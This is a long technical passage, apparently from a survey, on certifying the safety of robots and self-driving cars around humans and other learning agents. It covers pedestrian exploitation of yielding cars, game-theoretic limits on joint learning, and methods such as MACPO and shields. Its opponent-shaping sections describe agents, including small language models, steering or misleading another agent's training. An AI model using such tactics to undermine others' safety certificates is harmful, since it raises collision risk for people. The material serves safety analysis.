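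Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the car when it looked automated, though they only indicated this with a hand signal and didn't actually pull out. They also cut in more closely after overtaking it, but their following distance stayed about the same. The researchers' explanation is that a driver who cuts in relies on the car behind to keep its distance, whereas a driver who follows has to keep the distance themselves.

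The study also comes close to testing the effect of a certificate. Partway through, the researchers told some participants good things about the automated car and others bad things. In the group that heard good things, the average acceptable gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, while in the other group it barely changed (6.72 to 6.54 seconds). Good publicity therefore seems to have made people drive closer without any change to the car. But the groups had only nine and eight people, and a direct comparison between them found no significant difference.

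This is a problem for planners that rely on cooperation, because a planner trained on traffic between human drivers would predict that other drivers leave more room than these participants did.

Drivers also differ from one another. In a small Chinese field test cited by Soni and colleagues, drivers who believed in the technology followed an automated car more closely, while sceptics kept further back. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* found significant changes in behaviour in more than 90% of its driving-simulator participants, but the changes varied from person to person. A single correction for how people drive near automated cars would therefore fit many drivers badly. This favours methods that infer how each person behaves, as long as the types they consider include people who deliberately exploit the car.

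### Novelty and lasting change

Large and colleagues cite field studies in which pedestrians were aggressive towards a seemingly driverless car or played with it to test its sensors. Şahin and colleagues mention news reports of people harassing automated cars, from making rude gestures to pointing a gun, which led some companies to test unmarked vehicles. Curiosity will probably fade as the cars become ordinary, but hostility might not, since it can have causes other than novelty.

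Stepping out to save time is different because it works every time the car stops, so experience could strengthen the habit. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a virtual-reality study of 30 people, suggests how this might happen. The car's driving style affected how much people trusted it, and trust was strongly correlated with how they jaywalked and how close they came to a collision.

The Dutch field test found a small sign of learning. When drivers had to slow down behind the automated car before overtaking, they cut in more closely over successive encounters. There was no such trend when they overtook without slowing down. The experiment was short, so the drivers may only have been getting used to the test.

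None of these experiments followed the same people for weeks, so a company can't learn from them whether to recalibrate once, after the novelty has worn off, or to keep recalibrating because people are still learning.

### Cars that sometimes refuse to yield

One response to people who exploit a car is to make it less predictable. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a model called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a car approach the same point, and both choose at each step whether to go slow or fast. In the model's solution, each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so the car always poses a small threat.

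In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to slow them down too. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. The experimenter started the car closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which pushed the results towards an even split, so the 57% figure is a poor guide to what happens on ordinary streets.

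The model fitted people's behaviour best when it treated a collision as only as bad for them as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people knew the slow vehicle was unlikely to hurt them, and may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close pass more than a collision. A person on board could stop the vehicle at any time, and had to do so three times. All three times, the participants said they had been deliberately testing this safeguard and would have been less aggressive without it.

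With the payoffs used earlier, a car that relies on the threat of collision to deter people from stepping out must fail to yield to about 1% of those who do, which is far too often for anyone to certify it as safe. Soni and Fox propose that cars could rely instead on milder penalties, such as entering someone's personal space. If the pedestrian's payoff is −3 for a close pass, compared with −100 for a collision, the car must pass that close to more than a quarter of the people who step out. Close passes might deter people without hurting anyone, but they leave the car less room to stop if somebody stumbles.

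### Robotaxis become more assertive

Waymo has already changed how its cars drive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, especially because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

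One resident told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. An engineering professor saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

Ludwick's explanation is consistent with people having learned to take advantage of cars that yield, but it doesn't show that they did, because an overly cautious car would also get stuck in heavy traffic among people who had never seen one. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study, one participant described other vehicles cutting in while a robotaxi hesitated, but drivers also do this to hesitant human drivers.

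People who have learned that a car always waits may keep stepping out in front of it after a software update makes it less likely to wait. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving-simulator study in which people drove significantly differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. This supports recalibrating after each update.

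Crash figures alone don't show whether people have changed how they behave around self-driving cars. By its own comparison, Waymo has 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, and *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* gives the company's figure for crashes that injure pedestrians as 92% fewer. Even if both figures are exactly right, people may be stepping out in front of the cars more often. If step-outs doubled while the chance that one caused an injury fell by 96%, injuries would still fall by 92%.

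WDEF reported 696 crashes involving Waymos since 2021, but that count is no more informative, because it doesn't account for distance driven or who was at fault. Close calls might reveal more. The CNN investigation summarised by Maxwell described some involving pedestrians and cyclists, but individual cases can't show whether close calls are becoming more common.

### A study that could settle the question

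Waymo's expansion allows a better test. By August 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities and adding more, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Researchers could film the same crossings before robotaxis arrive in a city and for at least a year afterwards, and compare cities where the service starts at different times. At each crossing, they would measure how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same speed and distance.

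If people step out equally often in front of both, a model based on speed and distance is enough. If a difference appears and then fades, novelty mostly caused it, and the company should wait before recalibrating. If the difference appears and stays constant, recalibrating once may be enough. If it keeps growing, the company must keep measuring or prove safety against everyone who might step out.

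The researchers would also need to follow a group of local residents, because behaviour at a crossing can change when different people start using it, even if no individual learns anything. Some of the cars should look human-driven but move exactly like robotaxis, to separate people's reactions to the movement from reactions to robotaxis' reputation. The company should also introduce software updates in randomly chosen districts first, so that researchers can measure how people respond to each update.

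The required sample size is manageable. Researchers would need about 3,800 approaches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in step-outs from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, if the approaches were independent. The real number would be higher because repeated encounters with the same residents are not independent.

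## Why guarantees fail when several agents learn at once

People may take months to change how they behave around a robotaxi, but a machine can change overnight when its makers install retrained software. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of car fleets whose makers periodically retrain the driving policy on the fleet's own data. If two such fleets share a city, each fleet's certificate describes traffic that will change when the other fleet is retrained.

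### Markov games

A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents. Each agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. With two robots, A and B, the transition model is T(s′ | s, a, b), where a is A's action and b is B's.

If A treats B as part of its surroundings, B's policy π_B disappears into A's transition model, as the pedestrian's habits did in the MDP. It also disappears into the reward that A can expect from each action:

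R(s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · r_A(s, a, b)

where r_A is A's reward once both have acted. The transition model and the expected reward therefore both change whenever B learns.

Suppose the robots share a doorway that is too narrow for two. Each time they meet there, each robot either goes or waits. A robot earns 1 for getting through alone, loses 3 in a collision and gets 0 for waiting. If B goes with probability q, A's expected reward for going is (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q. At q = 0.2, a fifth of A's attempts end in a collision and its expected reward for going is 0.2. If retraining B raises q to 0.25 while A's policy stays the same, a quarter of A's attempts end in a collision and its expected reward for going falls to 0.

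A could try to predict B's policy instead of assuming it is fixed. Lin and colleagues describe two difficulties. B's policy drifts while A gathers data, so the data come from a mixture of old policies. B may also be modelling A, in which case A must work out what B expects A to do, what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on without end.

### The doorway example

A safety limit now requires the chance of a collision to be at most 0.05 per encounter. Each robot goes with probability 0.2, independently of the other. They collide with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is within the limit.

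The two robots belong to different companies, and each company wants its robot to get through more often. A's engineers assume that B will keep going with probability 0.2 and calculate that A may go with probability 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is the limit. B's engineers do the same calculation for B. Both certificates are correct, and both companies install their updates that night. The next day the robots collide with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a quarter above the limit.

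The limit allows any pair of probabilities whose product is at most 0.05. Either robot can have a probability of 0.25 if the other's is 0.2, but they can't both have 0.25. Each company checked only the change in its own robot, and nobody checked the two changes together.

Repeating the calculation doesn't fix the problem. Each company now observes the other robot going with probability 0.25, so it lowers its own robot's probability to 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The risk drops to 0.04, both companies go back up to 0.25, and the cycle repeats. The robots exceed the 0.05 risk limit every second day, and even their average risk, 0.05125, is slightly too high.

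This is a version of Binny and Dixit's recalibration loop. It would balance with both robots at about 0.224, but there each robot's response to the other has a sensitivity of exactly 1, so nothing damps the oscillation. A worst-case certificate would survive both updates because it assumes that the other robot always goes, but it would limit each robot to a probability of 0.05. (Some training algorithms repair the example by coordinating the updates.)

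### Does joint learning settle down?

If engineers could prove which policies the agents would settle on when learning together, they could certify those policies. The usual candidate is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own.

Without the safety limit, the doorway game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one robot always goes and the other always waits, so they never collide. In the third, each robot goes with probability 0.25, because going is then worth as much as waiting. The collision risk in this third equilibrium is 0.0625, so an equilibrium can be unsafe.

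Learning may also never reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Suppose the first player starts to favour heads. The second learns to show tails more often, so the first moves towards tails, the second moves back towards heads, and so on.

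To follow this in numbers, let u and v be how far the two players' chances of heads are above one half. If each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises their own payoff, the updates are

u ← u + k·v and v ← v − k·u

where k is the step size. Each round multiplies u² + v², the squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + k². With infinitely small steps the players would circle the equilibrium forever. With k = 0.1 they spiral outwards, and the distance doubles about every 140 rounds until one of them reaches 0% or 100% heads.

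Foerster and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a version of the game where players can react to the previous round. In 50 training runs, simple learners with exact gradients never ended at the equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list several better algorithms that provably converge in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Robots at a doorway aren't playing that kind of game, since both lose from a collision.

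### When players can't see each other's payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) traces the difficulty to what the players know. It calls a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Robots from competing companies are in this situation because each can observe the others' behavior but not the rewards their designers chose.

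The theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time that depend only on the players' current strategies. No uncoupled rule of this kind is guaranteed to converge to the Nash equilibrium, even if every game considered has only one. Convergence here means reaching the equilibrium from any starting point, with small deviations from it dying out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give examples of games where every such rule fails even if it only has to work for the example and games arbitrarily close to it.

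One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each of whom chooses between two actions and wants to differ from the next player. At the equilibrium, each player chooses either action with probability 50%. A small change in player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability to 51%, for example, and leave the others at 50%. Player 1 can't see that change. So when the others are at 50%, player 1's rule must leave player 1's probability unchanged at 51%, 49% or any other nearby value, because each is the equilibrium value in some game that looks the same to player 1.

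Player 1 therefore never corrects a deviation of their own, and neither do the other two. In the matrix that describes how small deviations develop, every entry on the diagonal is zero. Stability requires all the eigenvalues of this matrix to have negative real parts, which is impossible because they add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero.

The theorem doesn't cover every case. In some families of games, such as two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player's own payoffs reveal the other's, and uncoupled rules can converge. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can also find an equilibrium in which no one randomises, whenever one exists. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that in games with enough players, a simple rule finds such an equilibrium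 in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. But a robot that experiments at random will sometimes try unsafe actions before it reaches an equilibrium, so these results don't make learning safe in a real doorway.

A more recent approach gives each learner extra internal variables, such as a forecast of future payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that if a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action some of the time, at least one uncoupled rule of this kind converges to it from nearby starting points. They also construct pairs of games for which no single rule can learn the equilibria of both. Designers would therefore have to match the rule to the game, which is hard when they don't know the other side's payoffs.

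### When the equilibria form a loop

Knowing everyone's payoffs doesn't remove every obstacle. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) study continuous, deterministic rules under which players at a Nash equilibrium stay there. They call such a rule Nash convergent if some continuous function, known as a Lyapunov function, falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected group of equilibria. They prove that one game with two players and three actions each has no Nash-convergent rule in either continuous or discrete time.

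In that game, the equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no hole. A Nash-convergent rule would have to pull the whole space towards the loop while keeping every point on the loop fixed. This is topologically impossible, just as you can't shrink a rubber sheet onto its rim without tearing it.

The informal version of the result, that every rule fails to reach equilibrium from some starting points, is stronger than what the theorem proves. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that one simple rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. It picks an equilibrium in advance and moves straight toward it. In the loop game this rule isn't Nash convergent, because some of its paths run from one part of the loop to another. V has the same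 value at both ends of such a path, so it can't fall along the path.

The stricter definition still has some practical relevance because real robots always face some disturbance. Without a suitable V, even tiny disturbances can repeatedly carry the players away from equilibrium and back.

The theorem does allow rules that are Nash convergent in almost every game. The same rule is an example, because loops of equilibria require exact numerical coincidences in the payoffs. But using it requires knowing an equilibrium beforehand, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can find one in every game. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use randomness. For approximate equilibria, Milionis and colleagues found a whole region of games, with no exact coincidences required, in which no rule can both leave every approximate equilibrium in place and converge to them in the strict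 sense.

### New theorems in 2026

Biggar and colleagues asked whether players could compute a convergent rule, not just whether one exists. They proved that if a rule converges in every game, and players can efficiently compute both its next step and its Lyapunov function, then PPAD and CLS, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same. This matters for certification because an engineer could use the Lyapunov function to check that learning is still on course. It is still unknown whether a rule that converges in every game could be efficiently computable without an efficiently computable Lyapunov function. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that it couldn't, unless equilibria are easy to compute after all, and they prove that a common type of argument is unlikely to settle the question.

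Engineers train neural networks by taking small steps along a gradient, and a theorem from November 2026 is closer to this practice. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies local equilibria, where no player can see an improvement from a small change. In its example, two players each set three numbers between 0 and 1, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the payoffs are only quadratic. The local equilibria form a loop with six edges, plus one separate point. No continuous, deterministic method that stops at every local equilibrium can both make this whole set stable and attract the players to it from every starting point. The result covers common gradient methods, including versions with momentum.

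When the goal is an approximate equilibrium, the obstacle remains even if the payoffs change slightly. It doesn't apply to randomised methods or to methods that aim for one chosen equilibrium.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that learning will settle in every game. A company that knows its robot will share one doorway with one other robot might still prove that the two robots' particular learning rules converge. It would then have to show that the behavior they settle on is safe, and that the robots stay within the limit while they are learning.

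### Learning without regret

A player can achieve a weaker goal, called no regret, in every finite game. A player's regret after T rounds is what they would have earned by playing the best single action every time, against the same moves by the others, minus what they earned. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero or below as T grows, whatever the others do.

If everyone learns this way, the distribution of their past joint actions approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by ignoring the distribution and always playing one action. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because players also can't gain by changing their action after being told which one to play. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, even though they aren't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

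A traffic light at the doorway would produce a correlated equilibrium. Each time, it randomly picks one robot to see green and shows the other red. The robot with the green light earns 1 by going, and the other would lose 3 by ignoring its red light, so neither has a reason to disobey. Each robot gets through half the time, and they never collide.

But no-regret learning doesn't guarantee this result. In another correlated equilibrium of the same game, both robots go in one encounter out of seven, and each goes alone in three out of seven. A robot told to go then faces a one-in-four chance of a collision, which makes going exactly as good as waiting. The collision rate is about 14%, nearly three times the limit. Regret measures lost reward, so low regret limits collisions only as far as the rewards penalise them.

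As with adaptive conformal prediction, a safe average doesn't bound the risk at any given step. Suppose each robot independently goes with probability 0.4 in the morning and never goes in the afternoon, with equally many encounters in each shift. Each robot goes in 20% of encounters overall, so an engineer who multiplied the two averages would get a collision risk of 0.04. The actual average is 0.08, because both robots go only in the morning, when the risk is 0.16 per encounter. Adding two more shifts with as many encounters, in which neither robot goes, would lower the average to 0.04 and meet the limit, but the morning risk would still be 0.16.

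Learning can produce such swings even without a daily schedule. In matching pennies, players whose strategies circle the equilibrium choose heads half the time on average, but their current strategies never get closer to the equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues cite results in which average behaviour converges while day-to-day behaviour diverges, cycles or becomes chaotic. A certificate that must hold at every encounter therefore needs a bound on current behaviour, which no-regret learning doesn't provide.

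### Agents that shape what others learn

An agent can also choose its actions for their effect on what the others will learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), by Foerster and colleagues. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁ against the other agent's current parameters θ₂. LOLA instead tries to raise the return it will get after the other agent has taken its next learning step. Its update is

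Δθ₁ = δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ and η are the two agents' step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the other agent's policy matters to the LOLA agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the LOLA agent's policy changes the direction in which the other one learns.

Shaping can improve the results of joint learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent scores −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. In matching pennies, LOLA agents ended at the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases. When a LOLA agent played the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54, both better than the average for two ordinary learners.

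LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner whose parameters it can see or estimate. *COLA* (2022) argues that this assumption is wrong whenever the other agent is shaping too, and notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable points that ordinary learning would have preserved. Later methods need less information or handle more agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one of these, Advantage Alignment (2025), which works with more than two agents and when agents see only part of the situation.

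Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that small language models can also shape how another agent learns. Their shaper saw only the last round and a running count of earlier outcomes. Its opponent retrained after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the opponent's training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1.00 each.

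In chicken, two ordinary learners always ended with one swerving and the other going straight, but which one swerved varied between runs. Early in training, the shaper stopped swerving, and the other model learned to swerve every time. In the stag hunt, where players do best if they coordinate, shaping helped both players, raising average earnings from 1.30 to 3.96 each. The study used a single small model and games with two actions. Neither it nor the LOLA experiments included a safety limit, so the risk to certificates has to be worked out separately.

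At the doorway, robot A could copy the shaper's tactic in chicken by raising its probability of going from 0.2 to 0.5. Until B's next update, the collision risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, twice the limit. B's engineers then find that B can go with probability at most 0.1, and with that change the risk falls to the limit of 0.05. A now gets through alone in 45% of encounters, up from 16%. A's software will approve this plan if it checks the limit only against the policy it expects B to learn, because that check omits the encounters before B's update.

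A can also push B out of the region in which B's certificate holds. Suppose A lowers its probability to 0.1 for a few weeks. B's engineers measure this, calculate that B may safely go with probability 0.5, and install the update. When A returns to 0.2, the collision risk is again 0.1, because B's probability is twice the 0.25 that would be safe against A's usual behaviour. The adversary in *Deception Game* misled a car about its own type during a single encounter. Here A misleads B's training process over many encounters by choosing the data it learns from, even though B's engineers follow the correct procedure at every step.

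## Safety methods for agents that learn together

The two robots at the doorway exceeded their joint limit because each company checked its update against the other robot's old policy. Engineers can prevent this by coordinating the updates so that each accounts for the others. Where they can't coordinate, they can assume a maximum rate at which the other agents change and base the safety margin on that rate.

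### Updating one agent at a time

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduces MACPO, a method that coordinates the learners by making them take turns updating their policies. It applies to a constrained Markov game, in which each agent must keep its expected total cost under a limit. All the agents share one reward, so they form a team, unlike the robots of two rival companies.

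At the doorway, suppose robot A updates first and raises its probability of going through from 0.2 to 0.25. Given A's new policy, B can go through with probability at most 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, so B keeps its probability at 0.2 and the collision risk is exactly at the limit of 0.05. MACPO draws a new random order in each round, so the same agent doesn't always update first.

With neural networks, nobody can calculate the joint risk this easily, so MACPO's theory relies on an upper bound for each agent's cost:

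new cost ≤ old cost + L + ν · (D₁ + … + Dₙ)

L estimates how the agent's own update changes its cost if everything else stays the same. D₁ to Dₙ are Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard way to compare probability distributions. They measure how far each of the n agents' new policies is from its old one, in the state where the two differ most. The factor ν converts these divergences into a worst-case error. The agents update in turn, and each must keep its own bound under its limit while changing its policy so little that every other agent's bound also stays under its limit. The region in which an agent may change its policy is called a trust region, and each update leaves a smaller one for the agents that update later.

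Gu and colleagues prove that if the agents start with a safe joint policy, every later joint policy is also safe and the team's expected reward never falls. This guarantee covers every round and doesn't require the agents to settle on an equilibrium, so the impossibility theorems about learning don't rule it out.

The steps the theory allows are tiny. ν equals 4γM/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later costs and M is the most that one action can change the expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, ν is 39,600. If the cost is 0.01 below its limit, all the agents' movements can total at most 0.00000025. A robot that goes with probability 0.2 could raise that probability to about 0.2003.

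The practical algorithm therefore takes shortcuts, limiting the average policy change across states instead of the largest, using a fixed trust region, and replacing the reward and cost with linear approximations. If no step satisfies the constraint, it takes one that reduces the cost. It also doesn't track how much room under the constraint other agents have used, and it estimates each agent's cost against the others' old policies. With a large enough trust region, it could allow 0.25 for both robots and repeat the original mistake.

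Small steps keep any violation of the limit small. If both robots are at 0.22, each could go to 0.227 at most, and the joint risk would be 0.0517, only slightly over the limit. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) describes a version of MACPO that addresses this gap by accounting for earlier updates in a shared cost as well as in the reward.

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO on simulated robots that had to avoid walls and other hazards, with different agents controlling different limbs. Unsafe behavior quickly fell to almost zero, even when the initial policies were unsafe. An unconstrained method earned at least as much reward on every task but violated the safety constraints. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MACPO requires a lot of computation.

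### When penalties miss the safe policy

Gu and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian method, an alternative that takes less computation. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost, raising λ when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when under. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that for a single agent with a sufficiently general class of policies, the best value under the right penalty equals the best value under the constraint. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this equality can fail in cooperative problems with several agents.

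In an invented example, two robots earn a reward of 1 if they both try to lift a box and nothing if only one tries. Each robot's attempt causes 0.5 units of wear, and the expected total wear must be at most 0.5. If the robots decide independently, trying with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is pq and the expected wear is (p + q)/2. The best they can do within the limit is p = q = 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 0.25.

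A Lagrangian method maximises pq − λ(p + q)/2, where λ is the penalty. If λ is below 1, the best choice is for both robots always to lift, which has a cost of 1 and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the best choice is never to lift. At λ = 1, both of these policies score 0, while p = q = 0.5 scores −0.25. No value of λ makes the right policy the best choice, so the method may swing between unsafe and useless behaviour.

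A shared coin would solve the problem. If both robots lift on heads and rest on tails, they earn 0.5 at a cost of 0.5. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the gap disappears under certain conditions, but its proof requires a convex policy space, one that contains every mixture of its members. Robots that act independently don't meet this requirement because they can't produce the mixture of "both lift" and "both rest".

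Lagrangian methods can also fail when there is no duality gap. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must visit two areas. Under the ideal penalties, visiting both scores the same as staying in one, so a policy can be optimal for the penalised problem and still violate the constraints. An engineer therefore has to check whether the final policy meets the constraints, even if the penalties have stopped changing.

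### A shield over every robot

A shield is a safety filter for systems with a finite number of states and actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a single shield that covers all the agents. It checks their joint action at every step and replaces any unsafe one with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. At the doorway, the shield would let one robot through and hold the other back, whatever probabilities the two companies had trained into them.

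To build the shield, the researchers combine a rough model of the environment with a rule such as "two robots must never occupy the same square". They then solve a game to find the states from which some joint action can always keep the rule. This is like computing a safe set, except that the agents cooperate. The shield controls both robots, so it can move one out of the other's way.

The guarantee covers both training and use, and it doesn't depend on how the agents learn. Penalties alone did worse in the same study. Raising the collision penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two of four maps it led simple learners to stop pursuing their targets.

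The computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the researchers couldn't build a single shield for more than two on these maps. They therefore divided the space into blocks, each with its own shield. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it stays put. In two tasks with four agents, block shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without them, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. The blocks sometimes led to worse policies than a single shield, partly because robots had to wait at borders.

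*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses assume-guarantee contracts to build shields for individual agents. It also trains agents in sequence when their dependencies don't form a cycle. Training in sequence would suit a line of lorries in which each depends only on the one ahead. The robots at the doorway depend on each other, so neither can be trained first.

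### Barrier certificates as a contract

A shield that must approve every agent's actions becomes a bottleneck in a large group. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead give each agent its own control barrier function. This is the kind of safety margin that Cosner and colleagues used to divide responsibility between drivers. Each margin depends only on the agent and its neighbours, must start at zero or above, and may shrink only slowly when it is small.

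Suppose two drones have a margin of 4 metres, which may shrink by at most half its current size per second. They may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second now, but at no more than half a metre per second when the margin is 1 metre. The margin therefore takes at least 1.4 seconds to halve and never reaches zero.

Qin and colleagues prove that if every agent meets these conditions, which they call a "contract among agents", no two agents ever collide. An agent can't meet the conditions alone, because its margin also depends on how its neighbours move. If one drone approaches at 1 metre per second, as it learned to do in training, and the other runs different software and approaches at 3, they use up the 4-metre margin in one second.

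Neural networks learn both the margins and the policies, so the conditions may fail in situations that training didn't cover. Qin and colleagues give a statistical bound, but it applies to the training data, and a new controller leads the agents into new situations. They therefore repeatedly collect data with the latest controller and retrain. They argue that the difference between the training data and the situations the agents encounter becomes negligible once this process settles. Their method thus relies on a fixed point, as Binny and Dixit's recalibration loop does.

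In tests, controllers trained with 8 agents kept collision rates low, though not at zero, with up to 1,024 agents. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) developed a version that represents the agents as a graph. *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation* (2024) deals with machines with limited ability to brake or turn.

### If one agent leaves the scheme

These coordination methods all assume that every agent runs the agreed method. MACPO requires information about how much every agent's policy has changed, and a shared shield must be able to override every agent. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires less, because its contract covers only how a car drives, such as the distance it keeps.

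A warehouse operator that owns all its robots can meet this demand. Two rival companies would have to open their software to each other or to a third party, and each would have an incentive to understate its own changes so that it could keep more of the joint limit. A shield cannot overrule a pedestrian, so it would have to treat the pedestrian as an adversary and act more cautiously as a result.

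Coordination can fail even when every agent runs the right software. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that small disturbances to what a few agents observe can greatly increase a team's safety costs while its task reward stays normal. An operator who monitors only task reward would miss the problem. They also prove an upper limit on the increase, which grows with the square of the number of affected agents. They argue that shared safety rules can contribute to this vulnerability, because agents that rely on each other to respect the same boundaries become more predictable.

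### A budget for change

Without coordination, the ego agent can only react to a changing environment. A variation budget makes this problem manageable by limiting the total change over a period. This total is the sum of the largest changes in transition probabilities, rewards and costs from each episode to the next.

Theorists then bound two totals, regret and violation. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best safe policy for each episode, which may change between episodes. In no-regret learning, the comparison is with a single fixed action. Violation is the total amount by which costs exceed their limit. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, cites 2023 papers by Ding and Lavaei and by Wei and colleagues as examples of work that extends constrained reinforcement learning to such environments.

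A simplified calculation shows how a budget helps. Suppose a car estimates the risk of a manoeuvre from its last W episodes. The sampling error is roughly 1/√W, so using more episodes reduces it. But older episodes may be out of date. If the total change over T episodes is Δ, spread evenly, this adds an error of up to WΔ/T, which grows with W. The two errors balance at W = (T/Δ)^(2/3).

With a million episodes and a total change of 1, the best memory length is about 10,000 episodes, and the combined error is about 0.02 per episode. If the total change stays at 1 while the number of episodes grows, the error shrinks towards zero. But if the environment keeps changing by 0.001 per episode, the best memory length is 100 episodes and the error stays at about 0.2. As with other guarantees about averages, even a small total violation may be concentrated in a few dangerous episodes.

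Engineers can estimate a budget for changes in weather or brake wear from records, because these changes don't depend on how the car learns. Another learner's changes are harder to limit. A software update can use up months of budget overnight. In the doorway example, each robot's probability of going moved by 0.05 every day, which adds up to 5 after 100 days and 50 after 1,000. Because the total grows in proportion to time, the bound on the average error never shrinks.

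The ego agent's own learning can also change how other agents behave. When the ego agent A adapts to another agent B, B adapts to A's new policy, so a budget estimated while A's policy was fixed doesn't apply once A starts to learn. A learner that shapes others could even time its policy changes to do the most harm.

The two companies could create a budget by agreeing to limit how much updates can change a robot's behaviour each month. But this would be a slow version of MACPO's trust region, and would again depend on both companies keeping to the agreement.

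### Forecasting the next change

Several 2026 studies adjust safety constraints as conditions change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a simulated car that must merge onto a motorway. The context (traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise) may change between episodes but not within one.

The system infers the context from the start of each episode, forecasts later contexts, and uses conformal prediction to allow for forecast errors. It then makes a cautious prediction of the distance to other vehicles, and a safety filter rejects manoeuvres that would leave too little space.

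The table shows collision rates for two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO.

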